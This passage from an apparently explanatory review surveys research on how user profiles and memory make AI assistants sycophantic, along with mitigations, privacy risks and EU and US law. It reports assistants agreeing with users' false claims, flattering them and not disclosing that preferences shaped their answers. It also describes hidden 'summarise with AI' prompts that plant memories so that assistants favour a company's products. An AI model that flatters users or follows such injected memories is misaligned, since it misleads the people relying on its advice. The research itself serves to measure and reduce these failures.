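Profiles also had little effect on answers to factual questions. When the user stated a strong belief in a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions in law and philosophy, models' accuracy fell by about 14 or 15 points without a profile and 15 or 16 with one.

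### Matched and mismatched profiles

A profile might make an assistant more agreeable because it describes this particular user, or because any personal description makes the assistant friendlier. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these explanations using SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement from an assistant. Each message was written for one of 953 invented people and contained a claim that the researchers had already classified, for example as false, disputed or impossible to check.

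In this study, an assistant fails only if a claim calls for correction or qualification and the reply doesn't provide it, so agreeing with a user who is right does not count as a failure. The automated grader matched the majority of three human raters on 92 percent of 299 test cases.

Fourteen models answered every message under different conditions. The table shows the average change in inappropriate agreement compared with the message alone. The long conversations had about 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words.

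| What the model received before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The person's profile | +6.97 |
| A very different person's profile | +0.35 |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| A long conversation with the same person | +1.70 |
| A long conversation with a very different person | +2.2 |
| The person's profile, then the long technical conversation | +2.42 |
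| The person's profile, then their long conversation | +3.53 |

The matched profile raised the average failure rate from about 21.6 to 28.5 percent. All 14 models got worse, by between 0.3 percentage points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 (GPT-4o Mini). The mismatched profile made no detectable difference, so profile-like text alone was not enough to cause the effect.

Most studies of prediction lack this swapped-profile control, but this version was an easy test to pass. The researchers deliberately swapped in the profile of a very different person, and they had written each message to suit the original person. The correct profile was therefore relevant to the message as well as accurate. It may, for instance, have made the user's claim seem more credible without revealing anything about their wish for approval. Using the profile of a similar person would help to distinguish these explanations.

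With long conversations, however, someone else's conversation increased inappropriate agreement at least as much as the person's own, so a model can become more agreeable after a lot of personal talk, whoever it was with. A long technical conversation slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, which rules out length as the cause.

How users spoke affected the failure rate more than their profiles did. Without a profile, models failed 34.2 percent of the time when the message showed little openness to correction and 14.0 percent when it showed a lot. That gap of about 20 percentage points is nearly three times the average effect of a matched profile.

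Bhattacharjee and colleagues say the effects they measured are probably larger than those in ordinary use, because invented people express their preferences more clearly than real ones and the messages were designed to invite agreement. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which might have made the effects larger or smaller.

### Why the studies disagree

| | Jain and colleagues | Kelley and Riedl | Bhattacharjee and colleagues |
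|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Summary of a real user's chats | Random invented person | Invented person, matched to the question |
| Measure | Reply suggests no wrongdoing by the user | Which of two replies is more validating, open and so on | Reply fails to correct a claim that needs it |
| Main result | Up to 45 points more agreement | Warmer replies, no change in blame | 7 points more inappropriate agreement |

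The findings conflict most on the Reddit disputes, where profiles greatly reduced criticism of the user in Jain and colleagues' study but left blame unchanged in Kelley and Riedl's. Reply length may explain part of the difference. Jain and colleagues allowed only 75 words, so an added sympathetic sentence could replace the only critical one, while Kelley and Riedl's replies of about 250 words had room for both. But comparing pairs of replies should reveal even small changes in blame, so length and measurement are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

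The instructions are a more likely cause. Jain and colleagues told the models to base their answers on the user's personality, but Kelley and Riedl did not. If this explanation is right, a developer could make an assistant much more sycophantic by asking it to personalise everything, even if the profile is harmless.

The largest increases came from real profiles, even though invented ones are clearer and should have the larger effect, so whether a profile is real or invented matters less than expected. The two studies that tested long conversations broadly agree. In SycoDrift, 32,000 tokens of a person's own conversation added 1.7 points. In the study of real users, an average of about 34,000 tokens added between 2 and 12 points for four of the five models. The fifth, Llama 4 Scout, rose by 25 points, but its replies to long contexts were often nonsensical, and the researchers had to exclude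 15 of the 38 participants from that result.

Whether a profile is relevant to the question probably matters. Kelley and Riedl paired people with questions at random and found no systematic effect on factual questions. In SycoDrift, where the profile suited the question, inappropriate agreement with factual claims rose by about 5 points.

Kelley and Riedl attribute their mixed results to the assistant's role. In their account, a profile makes an adviser more willing to challenge the user but makes a debating partner more accommodating. SycoDrift suggests a simpler explanation, that the effect depends on whether the user has taken a position. Someone who asks an open-ended question may not have taken one, so the assistant can challenge how the question is framed without contradicting them. In a debate, and in SycoDrift, the user has made a claim and wants the assistant to accept it. An adviser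 with a profile may therefore be independent only until the user states an opinion.

Storing the user's mistaken beliefs poses a more direct risk, though none of these profiles was designed to do so. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant defers to beliefs retrieved from earlier conversations. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that memory systems carry users' errors into later answers, but carry corrections forward just as readily.

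### Does the assistant tailor its flattery?

In the story example, the assistant flattered Tom because his profile showed that he wanted validation. The experiments provide only limited evidence that current assistants do this. Kelley and Riedl had a model rate, from 1 to 5, how much each invented person would prefer validating replies. For each extra point, the odds that the personalised debate reply was the more open one were about 1.8 times as high. The models seemed to adjust their tone to the person.

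The evidence about substance is weaker. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also scored how much each of their invented people wanted validation. In their regression, a matched profile multiplied the odds of inappropriate agreement by 1.58 on average. The profile's effect was only about 7 percent larger for someone whose wish for validation was one standard deviation above average. Most of the increase therefore occurred regardless of how much the person wanted approval. This is consistent with Jain and colleagues' finding that understanding someone's personality better did not lead to more agreement.

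So far, a profile seems to make assistants more agreeable mainly by changing how they treat users in general. That could change if developers train assistants on individual users' reactions while giving them those users' profiles. The experiment with simulated users by Williams and colleagues shows what assistants could learn from such training. A small increase in average sycophancy could then hide a large increase for the people who most want to hear that they are right.

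## Detecting and reducing profile-driven sycophancy

### Why user ratings are a poor alarm

OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update partly because early users seemed to like it. Asking users to watch for excessive agreement helps only if they can recognise it. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with emotional support. GPT-5.6 answered about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The researchers scored how much each reply soothed the user, offered another way of seeing the problem, and endorsed the user's view of what had happened and who was to blame. Endorsement was almost unrelated to soothing, so a reply's warmth is a poor guide to whether it takes the user's side.

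Ninety-four American adults each read one of 30 sampled posts with its three replies and marked which of nine behaviours each reply contained, including three forms of endorsement. Two clinically trained raters did the same for 60 of the replies. Both trained raters found a form of endorsement in 30 cases, and a majority of the lay raters caught only 18 of them (60 percent). The lay majority agreed in 86 percent of the cases where both trained raters found none. At these rates, if 30 of every 100 cases contained endorsement, a lay majority would catch 18 and wrongly flag about 10 others.

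With so few cases, the true detection rate could be from 42 to 75 percent. The trained raters also agreed only moderately about endorsement (0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The 30 cases they agreed on were probably the clearer ones, so lay raters may miss even more of the subtle cases.

Overall ratings were even less informative. The friend replies endorsed the user's view more than the therapist replies did, but people rated them almost equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4). A developer who tracked only helpfulness would have missed this difference in endorsement. Two language models using the detailed scoring guide came closer to the trained raters' average on endorsement (0.63 and 0.65) than the lay raters did (0.41).

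Chi and colleagues did not judge whether the endorsement was deserved. A test for sycophancy has to allow for the possibility that the user is right, for example in blaming a landlord who has cheated them.

### A test with three profile conditions

The swapped-profile control can be adapted to test for sycophancy:

1. Write questions in which the user makes a claim, and have experts mark beforehand whether a good reply would agree, add a qualification or correct the user. Include claims that are true.
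2. Ask each question with no profile, with the user's own profile and with another person's profile. Keep any instruction to personalise the same throughout, because the instruction could itself increase agreement.
3. Repeat each question several times, and hide the condition from whoever scores the replies.
4. Score the substance. Count replies that fail to correct a claim that needs it, and separately count replies that challenge a claim that is true.
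5. Score the tone separately, including how warm and how direct the reply is.
6. Add questions that a model can answer well only by using the profile.

The last step is needed because a model could pass the rest of the test by ignoring the profile. In the earlier story example, the assistant would assess Tom's story with no profile, with Tom's profile and with Maya's. Explaining the contradictory ending more gently to Tom would change only the tone score, but not mentioning the contradiction would fail on substance.

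The pattern of failures helps to identify the cause. These percentages are invented:

| No profile | Another person's profile | User's own profile | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 35% | Information about this user increases agreement |
| 20% | 35% | 35% | Any personal description increases agreement |
| 35% | 35% | 35% | The model agrees too readily with or without a profile |

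SycoDrift, the test set by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, already includes these three conditions and has claims marked in advance. A developer would need about 600 questions per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 7-point rise, the size found there, or fewer if every condition uses the same questions. A handful of trial conversations is therefore unlikely to reveal a rise of that size.

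### What the benchmarks found

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests how assistants behave when they can draw on long conversation histories. Of its 1,700 questions, 400 test for sycophancy. Some of these contain a factual error related to the user's interests, some invite the model to take the user's side on a question of values, and the rest refer to a past event that the user never mentioned. The table gives scores out of 100, where higher means less sycophantic, and the ranges cover four memory systems.

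| Kind of question | GPT-4o mini, no memory | GPT-4o mini, with memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 81 | 38–44 | 89 | 56–62 |
| Values | 83 | 43–51 | 88 | 56–67 |
| False memories | 68 | 22–27 | 26 | 14–17 |

Memory made both models more sycophantic on all three kinds of question. But Gemini usually went along with false memories even when it had no stored memories, so most of its sycophancy on those questions was present without memory. Hu and colleagues also report that memory lowered overall scores by 26 to 61 percent across their experiments, though two-thirds of the overall score measures irrelevant personal references and repetitive answers rather than sycophancy.

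The PRISK benchmark separates the effect of a profile from that of retrieved memories. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a profile of ten attributes (such as age, job, health and preferences), memories of earlier conversations, both, or neither. The table shows the models' sycophancy scores, where higher scores mean less sycophancy.

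| Model | Neither | Memories | Profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.2 | 72.9 | 10.3 | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 | 52.1 | 1.2 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 44.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100 | 58.0 | 46.5 | 44.9 |
| Average of all 13 | 86.9 | 67.3 | 30.9 | 25.3 |

The profile caused a much larger drop in scores than the memories did. The size of that drop is harder to interpret because a language model judged how far each reply had moved towards the user's preferences, compared with a general reply. Some of that movement may be harmless, so the scores are better for comparing conditions than for estimating how often a model misleads people.

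Wang and colleagues also reversed the preference in the profile, and 94.8 percent of replies switched sides. In another test, they took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic replies and tried each with 20 different sets of personal information. They classed 57.8 percent as showing a general tendency and only 5.5 percent as specific to a particular profile. The two results are compatible if the models tend to follow whatever preference they are given, regardless of who holds it.

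Neither benchmark's sycophancy score would penalise a model for ignoring its user. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen et al., 2026) addresses this by including both 200 sycophancy questions and 100 questions that require the model to use a stored memory. Across 18 models, the median failure rate on the sycophancy questions was 97 percent. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model, but Claude Opus 4.5 was the best at using helpful memories, so a ranking on one measure can't replace a ranking on the other.

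### Withholding, moving or filtering the profile

The simplest remedy is to leave the profile out when a question has the same answer for everyone. This shouldn't make answers less useful and may improve them. In PRISK, adding a profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3 percent on questions about maths, common sense and general knowledge.

Withholding the profile can make answers worse when a question only looks impersonal. For example, the safe dose of a painkiller can change if the user is pregnant or has kidney disease. Deciding which questions need personal information is also hard to automate. PRISK's memory condition used a routing step to decide, from the question, whether to retrieve anything, yet the average sycophancy score still fell from 86.9 to 67.3.

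Withholding the profile is also least useful where sycophancy is worst. Kelley and Riedl found that profiles had little effect on factual questions, and one model agreed with users' false beliefs 57.2 percent of the time with a profile, compared with 67.8 percent without one. The largest increases in agreement have occurred in personal disputes, where an adviser has the most reason to know something about the user.

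Moving the profile further from the question is a weaker version of the same remedy. In SycoDrift, putting a long technical conversation between them reduced the profile's own effect on inappropriate agreement from 7.0 to 3.9 points. The distance probably also makes the model less likely to use helpful facts from the profile, such as an allergy, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this.

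A developer can instead have a second model remove only the misleading parts of a profile. Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, asked eight models questions about companies' financial reports and added invented user preferences that contradicted the correct answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 87 to 49 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83 to 24 percent. Adding neutral information had little effect. When another model filtered out the preferences first, GPT-5.2 reached 67 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 61 percent. Across the eight models, filtering recovered a little over half of the lost accuracy.

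That experiment used only misleading preferences, so it can't show how often the filter would delete a useful one, such as a client's wish for low-risk investments. The filter also adds a model call to every request. Without the filter, though, users may get no warning that their preferences have influenced an answer. GPT-5.2 did not acknowledge this influence in 76 percent of its wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues also tried training a model on examples containing misleading preferences, but it remained vulnerable to them.

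### Changing what the assistant stores

An assistant could remember a user's needs and goals but not their opinions. It would know that someone is saving for a house, but not that they think a particular share is certain to rise. None of these studies tested exactly this rule, but the reversed preferences in PRISK suggest that it would remove an important source of one-sided answers. The assistant would probably still soften its tone, since in Kelley and Riedl's staged debates, profiles containing only demographics had almost as much effect as full ones.

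Forgetting a user's opinions also has a drawback. Jain and colleagues suggest that in political discussions an assistant should recognise the user's views and introduce other perspectives where appropriate. It can't identify which perspectives are missing if it has no information about those views.

Better evidence supports storing the other half of the conversation. *Recalling Too Well* used simulated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, then asked a question where the misconception points to a wrong answer. It counted how often a model switched to the user's wrong answer after answering correctly without any context. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7 percent of the time when it was given the whole conversation, but 41.2 percent when it was given only the notes made by Mem0, a popular memory system.

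Mem0 mainly recorded what the user had said and lost the assistant's corrections. It made almost no difference to the later answers whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7 percent) or challenged it (42.1 percent). When the user had conceded the point, the rate fell to 6.9 percent, because the concession was in the user's own words.

The researchers tried three changes to Mem0 and checked each on a separate test of how well the system remembers facts from long conversations.

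| Version | Switched, moral questions | Switched, science questions | Correct on memory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mem0 | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be mistaken | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's replies also stored | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Written summary of both sides | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The written summary did best and did not lower scores on the memory test. However, the researchers' version could not update old summaries, so contradictions would build up over months of use. To get Mem0 to store the assistant's replies, the researchers had labelled them as the user's, so the notes often attributed both the misconception and its correction to the user. A better system would record who said what. The memory test covers only recall of facts, so it doesn't measure whether the assistant's advice remained as well suited to the user.

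### Cautioning the model and rechecking its reply

A written caution is easy to add, but how much it reduces the model's usefulness varies. *MemSyco-Bench* tested an instruction telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memories only when appropriate. The instruction improved accuracy by 31.6 percent on questions where a memory conflicted with the evidence, when the model had the full conversation history. It reduced accuracy by 13 to 21 percent on questions that called for personalisation, across the memory set-ups tested.

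*Does doubling a user profile change the effect of an instruction*, a small experiment with GPT-5.2, found a better trade-off using PersistBench's questions. The instruction told the model to ignore any memory that was not directly relevant to the question, and not to assume that the user's stored beliefs were true. It cut sycophantic failures from 58 to 41.5 percent. Failures to use relevant information rose from 18 to 19 percent, a difference of one answer in 100, so the true increase could be larger. The more specific wording may have helped, but the models and questions also differed.

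Asking the model to reconsider can make its answers less accurate. In *MemSyco-Bench*, asking "Are you sure?" after the model answered lowered average accuracy by 10 to 28 percent, depending on the memory system. The misleading memory was still in the model's context, and the question gave it no reason to doubt that particular memory.

PRISK tested a more targeted check, in which the model reasons about whether it needs the profile and memories before answering. GPT-5.4 mini's sycophancy score rose from 20.3 to 48.0, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.4 to 21.0. Both remained far below their scores without personal information (99.5 and 55.1). The check required extra computation, but the models also recommended 5 to 14 percentage points more of the options that would be useful to the user. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the check made the models discard personal details they needed.

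Hu and colleagues found a clearer trade-off when they tested five ways of checking or condensing memories before GPT-4o mini answered. The more effective methods raised the overall OP-Bench score by up to 20 percent, but they often lowered scores on a test of how well the model remembered the user, by up to 8.5 percent. Methods that preserved memory scores raised the OP-Bench score by no more than 6.7 percent.

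In all these checks the model could still see the personal information. A stricter check would generate a second reply without the profile and compare the two verdicts. If the assistant calls a business plan sound with the profile and unsound without it, something in the profile has changed its judgement. This doubles the computation needed for each reply. Some of the differences will also be legitimate, because a plan that is reckless for one person may be affordable for another. The check therefore has to identify which fact about the user justifies the change.

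### Adapting only the tone

The last remedy lets the profile affect how the assistant speaks but not what it concludes. In principle this keeps much of the benefit of personalisation, but it assumes that a model can become warmer without becoming more likely to agree with the user.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer and compared each with its original version. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and the gap was largest when users expressed vulnerability. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), found that warmth training increased errors more when the user had stated a false belief. Warm models may therefore be most misleading for the people who most need a gentle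 tone.

The emotional-support study shows that the link isn't inevitable. Chi and colleagues changed the model's role through its prompt, without retraining it. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the replies differed from the default ones.

| Behaviour | As a friend | As a therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframing | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsing | +0.21 | −0.10 |

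The therapist replies were the most soothing and the least likely to endorse the user's view, and people found them about as helpful as the others. They may have endorsed less because a therapist's role includes questioning how a client sees things, while a friend's role includes loyalty. Training a model to sound warm may teach it to agree with users as well as comfort them, unless the training also rewards correcting them.

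The reduction in endorsement was small, and these replies adapted to a role rather than to a user's profile. Kelley and Riedl did use profiles, which made models more validating without increasing agreement with false factual beliefs. However, the profiles also made replies in debates more tentative, which could leave a user unsure whether the assistant had corrected them.

Enforcing the separation is therefore safer than relying on an instruction about tone. The assistant can reach its verdict without the profile, then use the profile to choose the wording, and then check that the verdict has not changed. None of these studies tested that full sequence. It needs at least two model calls per reply, and it would give bad advice whenever the right answer depends on the person, unless facts such as an allergy, a pregnancy or a lack of savings were available at the first step, so someone still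 has to decide which parts of a profile count as evidence.

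## Privacy, consent and the law

### What a psychological profile can reveal

A company that personalises its assistant holds a psychological record of each user, whether or not the record improves the replies. People with depression or anxiety disorders tend to score high on neuroticism, so a high score is some evidence about a user's mental health, though not a diagnosis. A series of PANAS ratings can reveal more, because weeks of low positive affect and high negative affect are typical of depression. Someone who agreed to rate their mood may not have meant to disclose signs of depression.

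The record can also show how and when to put pressure on someone. Muse, the personal assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, keeps notes on which prompts work on each user. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) quotes an example from Muse's internal instructions: "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." That note could help time a loan offer as easily as a reminder to take medicine. If a company also knows the user's mood at each hour, it can make the offer when they are tired or upset.

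Inaccurate profiles can do harm too. Zhu and colleagues found that the trait scores a model infers are inaccurate, but an insurer might trust them because they are consistent. The people being scored can't dispute the scores if they don't know they exist.

### Inferences from ordinary conversations

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memories (facts the user stated) from inferences (conclusions the user never stated). In the paper's example, Alice asks a chatbot to help write an email to her manager requesting sick leave. She hasn't described her job, her health or how she gets on with her manager, but a model can make plausible guesses about all three.

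A model can infer a detailed profile from one conversation. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) examined how many of 21 attributes a model could infer from a single conversation about mental health. In the most extreme case, the model correctly inferred 15, including demographic, socioeconomic and clinical details, without special prompting. Most conversations will reveal less, but the result shows that deleting names and addresses doesn't make such a conversation private.

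Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own chat histories. Each person rated about 12 inferences. Participants picked half of these themselves, and the software picked the rest for being sensitive. They rated 77 percent of the 215 inferences as accurate and were mostly comfortable with them, with an average comfort rating of 4.0 out of 5. However, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

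People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when the inferences surprised them. Average comfort was 1.7 for these, compared with 3.2 for inferences that people found intrusive but expected. One participant learned that the system had inferred she might be socially isolated. She didn't dispute it, but she hadn't realised that her earlier chats could lead to that inference. A general consent notice does little about this problem, because people deciding whether to consent can't weigh disclosures they don't foresee.

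These figures may understate how much users worry about privacy. The participants were few, knew a lot about AI, and had agreed to upload their chat histories to a research tool, which the most worried users would be less likely to do.

### Details in the wrong context

Someone may want an assistant to remember their depression when it suggests a therapist, but not when it drafts a letter to their landlord. In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the setting where the person shared it, so using the same fact can be appropriate in one reply and violate privacy in another.

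PersistBench, the benchmark by Pulipaka and colleagues, has 200 questions on this problem in addition to its questions on sycophancy. Each of the 200 comes with stored memories from other parts of the user's life that are irrelevant to the answer. These memories inappropriately influenced the median model's reply in 53 percent of cases. In some of the worst cases, details about someone's education and early experiences appeared in answers about health. As with the sycophancy questions, the researchers had searched for cases that made models fail, so everyday rates are probably much lower.

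Even a low rate adds up over many tasks. *It Takes Two* (2026) used CIMemories, a benchmark in which an assistant has to decide which personal details each task calls for. After 48 tasks, a small Qwen model had inappropriately revealed about 26 percent of the details at least once. If the risk were equal and independent for each task, a chance p of revealing a detail would become

1 − (1 − p)⁴⁸

and a p of only 0.6 percent would be enough to reach 25 percent. Training the model to judge what each context called for kept the total below 5 percent.

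Improving a model's judgement doesn't protect the stored files. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, October 2026) reported that Muse was exposing sensitive chat logs to the public and that nobody needed hacking skills to see them.

### Weak control over memory

ChatGPT users can read and delete what the assistant has saved about them, but they rarely decide what it saves. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, who had used their legal right to a copy of their data and donated it to research. The histories contained 2,050 saved memories, and ChatGPT had saved 96 percent of them without an explicit request from the user. The researchers identified requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some that users phrased differently.

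About 52 percent of the memories contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. About 7 percent, which may overlap with the first group, contained data in the categories that EU law protects most strictly, usually about health. More than half of the participants had at least one memory containing such data. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asks. The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the memories, and its labels for the legal categories matched those of human annotators only 74 percent of the time.

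Deletion can also be incomplete. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes tests by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, in which chatbots sometimes brought back memories the user had deleted. When someone tells Muse to forget something, the original message may stay in the chat. According to TIME, Muse has instructions not to point this out.

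Outsiders can also add to an assistant's memory without the user noticing. CJR reports that Microsoft's security researchers found more than 50 prompts that 31 companies had hidden behind buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. The prompts instructed the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. A user who never checks the stored memories would mistake the resulting advice for the assistant's own.

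Muse also builds profiles of its users' contacts, including those who don't use Muse. It records how users met them, what they argue about, and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group. Meta told TIME that users control the information Muse has, but their friends have no such control. Users can open the files Muse keeps about them, which is more than many services offer, though few people are likely to look.

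### Reuse for advertising and persuasion

On 16 December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its apps. Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees advertisements for hiking boots. The change applied in "most regions". Users can adjust their advertising preferences, but TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see* reports that they can't opt out.

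Meta says it does not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show advertisements. That list closely follows the EU's special categories of personal data. It omits personality, loneliness and bad moods, though an advertiser might find any of these more useful than trade union membership. Meta told TIME that data from Muse, a separate product, does not go to the advertising system. Muse sends Meta general lessons from users' conversations, such as when nudges are most persuasive, after removing names and other identifying details.

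Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues rated their comfort with the AI company using an inference to improve conversations at 3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for use by advertisers and 2.34 for use by outside services that act on a user's behalf. They felt they had made a bargain with the chatbot company, and that advertisers and outside services were not part of it.

*How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports three experiments, with 618 people in total, that bear on how much an advertiser could gain from someone's personality scores. In the first, GPT-4 wrote messages promoting a flu vaccine and a smartwatch, tailored to people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. Each of 189 participants compared the high and low versions without knowing that they were tailored.

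Matching the message to the reader had a detectable effect in only one of the four combinations. More conscientious people preferred the vaccine message written for conscientious readers about 0.7 standard deviations more strongly than less conscientious people did. In the smartwatch messages, the model had changed the argument as well as the style. The version for less open people described health monitoring and payments, while the version for more open people called the watch a work of art. Personality matching worked more reliably when Xu and colleagues kept the main selling points the same and varied only the style.

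Participants overall preferred the vaccine message written for less open people by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations, a larger effect than that of the successful personality match. An advertiser may therefore gain more from finding the best general message than from profiling its audience. The experiments measured which message people found more persuasive, not whether they got a vaccine or bought a watch. Still, they show that a company with a crude personality score and an ordinary language model can sometimes make a message more appealing to a particular person.

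### What EU data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. Almost everything in a user's profile qualifies, including a note that they like short answers, because information attached to someone's account relates to that person whatever it says. Dash and colleagues classified only 28 percent of ChatGPT's memories as personal data, but they judged each memory by its text.

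The GDPR also defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates someone, for example by predicting their health, preferences or behaviour. Predicting how a reader will feel about a news post is therefore profiling, and so is inferring a user's traits to adapt a reply. Profiling is lawful if the company has a legal basis, usually consent, a contract that makes the processing necessary, or a legitimate interest that the person's interests do not override.

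A company can't rely on the contract basis just because personalisation is useful. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice said that processing must be objectively indispensable to the contract. It doubted that personalised content met this test for a social network, since the network could operate without it. A general chatbot can also operate without a profile, so the same reasoning would probably apply.

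Two principles limit what a company can do even when it has a legal basis. Purpose limitation means it must specify why it collects data and can't later use the data for an incompatible purpose. Someone who completes a mood questionnaire to get better emotional support has not agreed to its use in advertising. Data minimisation means the company may process only the data necessary for the stated purpose. In 2024, in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the Court ruled that Meta could not use all the personal data it held to target advertising without limits on time or type of data.

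Stricter rules cover special-category data, which includes data about health, sex life, political opinions, and religious or philosophical beliefs. Processing it is prohibited unless an exception applies, and the realistic exception for a consumer assistant is explicit consent. The Court has interpreted these categories to include inferences. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal sexual orientation, and in 2024 that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data, even though the medicine might be for someone else. Even an uncertain inference can therefore count as special-category data.

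No ruling has settled how this applies to a psychological profile, but the cases suggest the following.

| Part of the profile | Likely status |
|---|---|
| A diagnosis the user mentioned | Special category |
| A prediction that the user is probably depressed | Special category, even if it is wrong |
| Political or religious views inferred from chats | Special category |
| Big Five scores | Ordinary personal data, unless someone uses them to infer health or beliefs |
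| One mood rating | Uncertain |
| Months of mood ratings | Probably special category, especially in a wellbeing app |

The GDPR separately restricts decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job applicant. Such decisions require explicit consent, a contract that makes them necessary, or specific authorisation in law. In the first two cases, the person can ask for a human to review the decision. An assistant's choice of tone does not have effects this serious. The EU Court of Justice decided in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A personality score might be treated the same way, for example if an employer rejects applicants mainly because of a model's conscientiousness score.

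People can also obtain a copy of their data, correct it, have it deleted in many circumstances, and refuse its use for direct marketing, including any related profiling. The Digital Services Act bans platforms such as Facebook from showing advertisements that target people through profiling based on special-category data.

These rules may soon change. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU announced the member states' position on amending the GDPR and other digital laws (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council would keep the existing definition of personal data and make it easier to train AI. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing GDPR rules continue to apply.

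### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for emotion recognition, but they don't cover most of the systems in these experiments. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, meaning data from technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics. This includes a model that estimates someone's mood from their face or tone of voice, but not one that works from a PANAS questionnaire, a written diary or a chat history.

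The same limit affects the Act's ban on inferring emotions at work and in education, which has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission, in its 2025 guidelines, interprets it as applying only to biometric systems. Under that interpretation, the ban covers analysing how someone types but not what they write. An employer could therefore fall under the ban for measuring stress from an employee's typing rhythm, but not from the words. The GDPR would still apply in both cases.

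Some of the Act's other bans, in force since February 2025, apply to any kind of data. One prohibits AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The company need not have intended this, because the ban covers effects as well as objectives. Sycophancy about a short story would fall well short of this threshold, but the ban might cover an assistant that learned when a compulsive gambler felt lonely and then deceived them into betting.

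Another ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a particular social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. Disability includes long-term mental impairments, so the ban protects some people with mental illness. It leaves out many other weaknesses that a profile can reveal and personalised persuasion could exploit, such as high agreeableness, a craving for approval or a temporary bad mood.

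Two further bans explicitly cover personality. The first prohibits using AI to predict, solely from profiling or a personality assessment, whether a person will commit a crime. The second prohibits scoring people over time on their behaviour or personality if this leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated area of life.

### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so protection depends on the state and the kind of company. These are the main rules for psychological profiles.

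| Law | What it covers | Effect on a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair or deceptive business practices | A company can't break its promises about privacy |
| HIPAA, the federal health privacy law | Health insurers, most health providers and their contractors | Usually doesn't apply to a general chatbot |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Larger businesses with data on Californians | People can see, correct and delete their data, and stop its sale |
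| Washington My Health My Data Act | Health data that HIPAA doesn't cover | Collection needs consent unless it is necessary for the service; sharing generally needs separate consent |
| Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots | Chatbots that people would take for a therapist | Companies can't generally sell what users say or use it to target advertisements |

California's privacy law explicitly defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, attitudes or intelligence. The state's attorney general advised in 2022 that people who ask for their data are entitled to these inferences, even if the business generated them itself.

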